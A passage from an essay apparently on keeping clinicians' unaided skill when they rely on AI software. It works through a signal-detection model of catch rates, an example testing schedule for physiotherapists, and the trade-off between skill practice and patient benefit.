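Gan and Gan offer a way to calculate how much unaided skill an organisation needs. They measure a reviewer's ability to tell bad work from good with an index that psychologists call d′ (d-prime). To avoid confusion with the catch rate d, it is called S here:

S = z(d) − z(f)

Here d is the share of unsafe plans the reviewer catches, and f is the share of sound plans she changes needlessly. z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(5%) is −1.645, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A reviewer who catches half of the unsafe plans and changes 5% of the sound ones has an S of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who changes plans at random has an S of 0, however many she changes.

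The square of this index is the sum of three sources of information:

S² = B + K + C

B is what someone without special training would notice, K is the skill that comes from training and practice, and C is what the software adds. In one of Gan and Gan's illustrations, B is 0.25 and K is 2.46. Good software adds 6.25 and very good software adds 16. The formula then shows what happens to the catch rate if staff double their skill, with f fixed at 5%:

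| | Current skill | Double the skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 50.0% | 73.5% | 23.5 points |
| Good software | 91.1% | 95.8% | 4.7 points |
| Very good software | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

The model's main result is that as the software improves, a manager who watches only everyday results has less reason to pay for practice. But experts need the skill most when the software fails, and by then it is too late to start training.

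Skill also fades during a long failure. If K* is the skill needed to meet the clinic's target, q is the share of skill that survives each month and new training takes L months to help, the clinic must start with at least:

K = K* ÷ q^(L − 1)

Suppose a clinic wants its physiotherapists to catch 80% of unsafe plans without software, while needlessly changing 10% of sound ones. The target S is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and its square is 4.51. Subtracting the 0.25 that anyone would notice gives a K* of 4.26. If staff lose 10% of their skill a month and retraining takes four months to help, they must start with 4.26 ÷ 0.9³ = 5.84, which corresponds to catching about 88% of unsafe plans. Staff who caught exactly 80% at the start would fall below the target before the training took effect.

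The loss rate here is invented, and so are Gan and Gan's. Their formula assumes that the expert and the software contribute independent information. If both rely on the same referral letter, and it omits the beta-blocker, their information is not independent. The reserve calculation assumes that someone has noticed the failure, that the clinic has no training already under way, and that working without the software does not rebuild skill. It probably does, so the real requirement may be lower. The model does not cover automation bias, although tests with and without the software could reveal it.

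A minimum standard need not be prohibitively expensive. In the illustration, requiring staff to catch at least half of all errors during any failure adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best software and nothing to the others. A clinic can also become more cautious while the software is down. If the staff with the best software accept 20% false alarms instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, up from 21.5%. For a physiotherapist, that could mean postponing more first sessions and phoning more doctors.

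### An example schedule

The following schedule is an example for a physiotherapist who treats heart patients. Nobody has validated its intervals or pass marks. Sánchez also proposes regular checks of unaided performance, but says the right frequency is unknown.

| How often | What the clinic tests or asks for | What follows a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the software arrives | 40 recorded cases, half with an unsafe plan | Training before she starts to use the software |
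| Every week | Two complete plans for new patients, written before she opens the software's | A colleague settles any disagreement about safety before the patient starts |
| Every three months | 20 recorded cases with the software off, 10 with an unsafe plan. She should catch at least 7 and change no more than 2 sound plans | A second set within two weeks. If that is also poor, a colleague checks her heart patients' plans while she practises and retakes the test |
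| Twice a year | A three-hour simulated failure with invented patients. In one session the software is down, and in the other it runs normally but ignores medication | The clinic changes its emergency procedure, for example by postponing more patients |
| Once a year | The software alone, on 40 recent cases with agreed answers | The clinic stops releasing plans for the affected patients and informs the provider |

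If each weekly plan takes 12 extra minutes and each test case takes three, she spends about 28 hours a year on the regular work. The simulated failures need to include both an outage and missing medication because only the outage is obvious.

The quarterly test is small, so it will sometimes give the wrong result. A physiotherapist who catches 80% of unsafe plans overall would catch fewer than 7 out of 10 on about one test in eight. One whose rate had fallen to 50% would still catch 7 or more about one time in six. The second set protects good staff from failing by chance, but it also gives someone whose skill has declined another chance to pass. Even 100 unsafe and 100 sound cases would not reliably detect a small decline, according to Gan and Gan, so the clinic should look at several quarters together. A poor result should lead to practice and temporary supervision, as it does for reactor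 operators. It should not affect pay, because that would give staff a reason to study for the test instead of maintaining the skill.

A strength coach could use the same timetable with different tasks. Each week he could write one athlete's next training block from the log before opening the app. Every three months he could watch recorded squats, choose the next load and say which lifters should stop. He could then compare his answers with those of two experienced coaches. If he did badly, one of them could review his programmes for a month. A coach who works alone would need to arrange this with another gym.

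### What practice without AI costs the client

If AI makes care better, a session without it may be worse for the client. Natali and colleagues cite a neurosurgery paper suggesting that surgeons might lose less skill if they kept emphasizing manual work, but that this could conflict with their duty to give patients the best available treatment.

Colonoscopy shows how much patients can lose when doctors practise without AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. At those rates, a doctor who did 30 colonoscopies a year without AI for practice would find adenomas in about 12 patients instead of 16. Most of the additional growths found with AI were small, and the trial did not measure how many people later developed cancer, but few patients would want an adenoma to be missed.

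Commit-first review, as in the weekly exercise in the schedule, can avoid much of this drawback because the patient benefits from both the expert's judgement and the AI's. Natali and colleagues report a similar suggestion for breast screening. However, an expert who knows that a check is coming may take less care than one working alone. Commit-first review also doesn't work for real-time tasks, such as deciding whether to stop a patient halfway up a flight of stairs.

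Staff can practise on recorded cases and simulations without putting clients at risk. A clinic can also use them to rehearse rare events and give staff immediate feedback, which staff seldom get from real patients. Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases in ordinary work, so a clinic has to check that range for each task.

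For exercise, recorded cases should suit decisions based on documents and video, such as spotting a missing drug or a leaning trunk. They are less useful for learning to judge how far a stiff knee will bend. An actor could play a patient who rates his pain as two while gripping the rail, but could not reproduce the feel of the joint. Physiotherapists need real patients for that. An app cannot examine a knee by hand, so they can practise without withholding anything from the patient.

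Sessions entirely without AI are easiest to justify where nobody has shown that AI improves the result, which is still the case for most exercise prescription. In the comparison of programmes for five orthopaedic patients, the experienced kinesiologist outscored GPT-5 every time, so her clients would probably have lost nothing if she had worked without it. If later trials show that software prevents injuries, a clinic should have its experts do more of their unaided practice on recorded cases, and tell clients when a session won't use the software.
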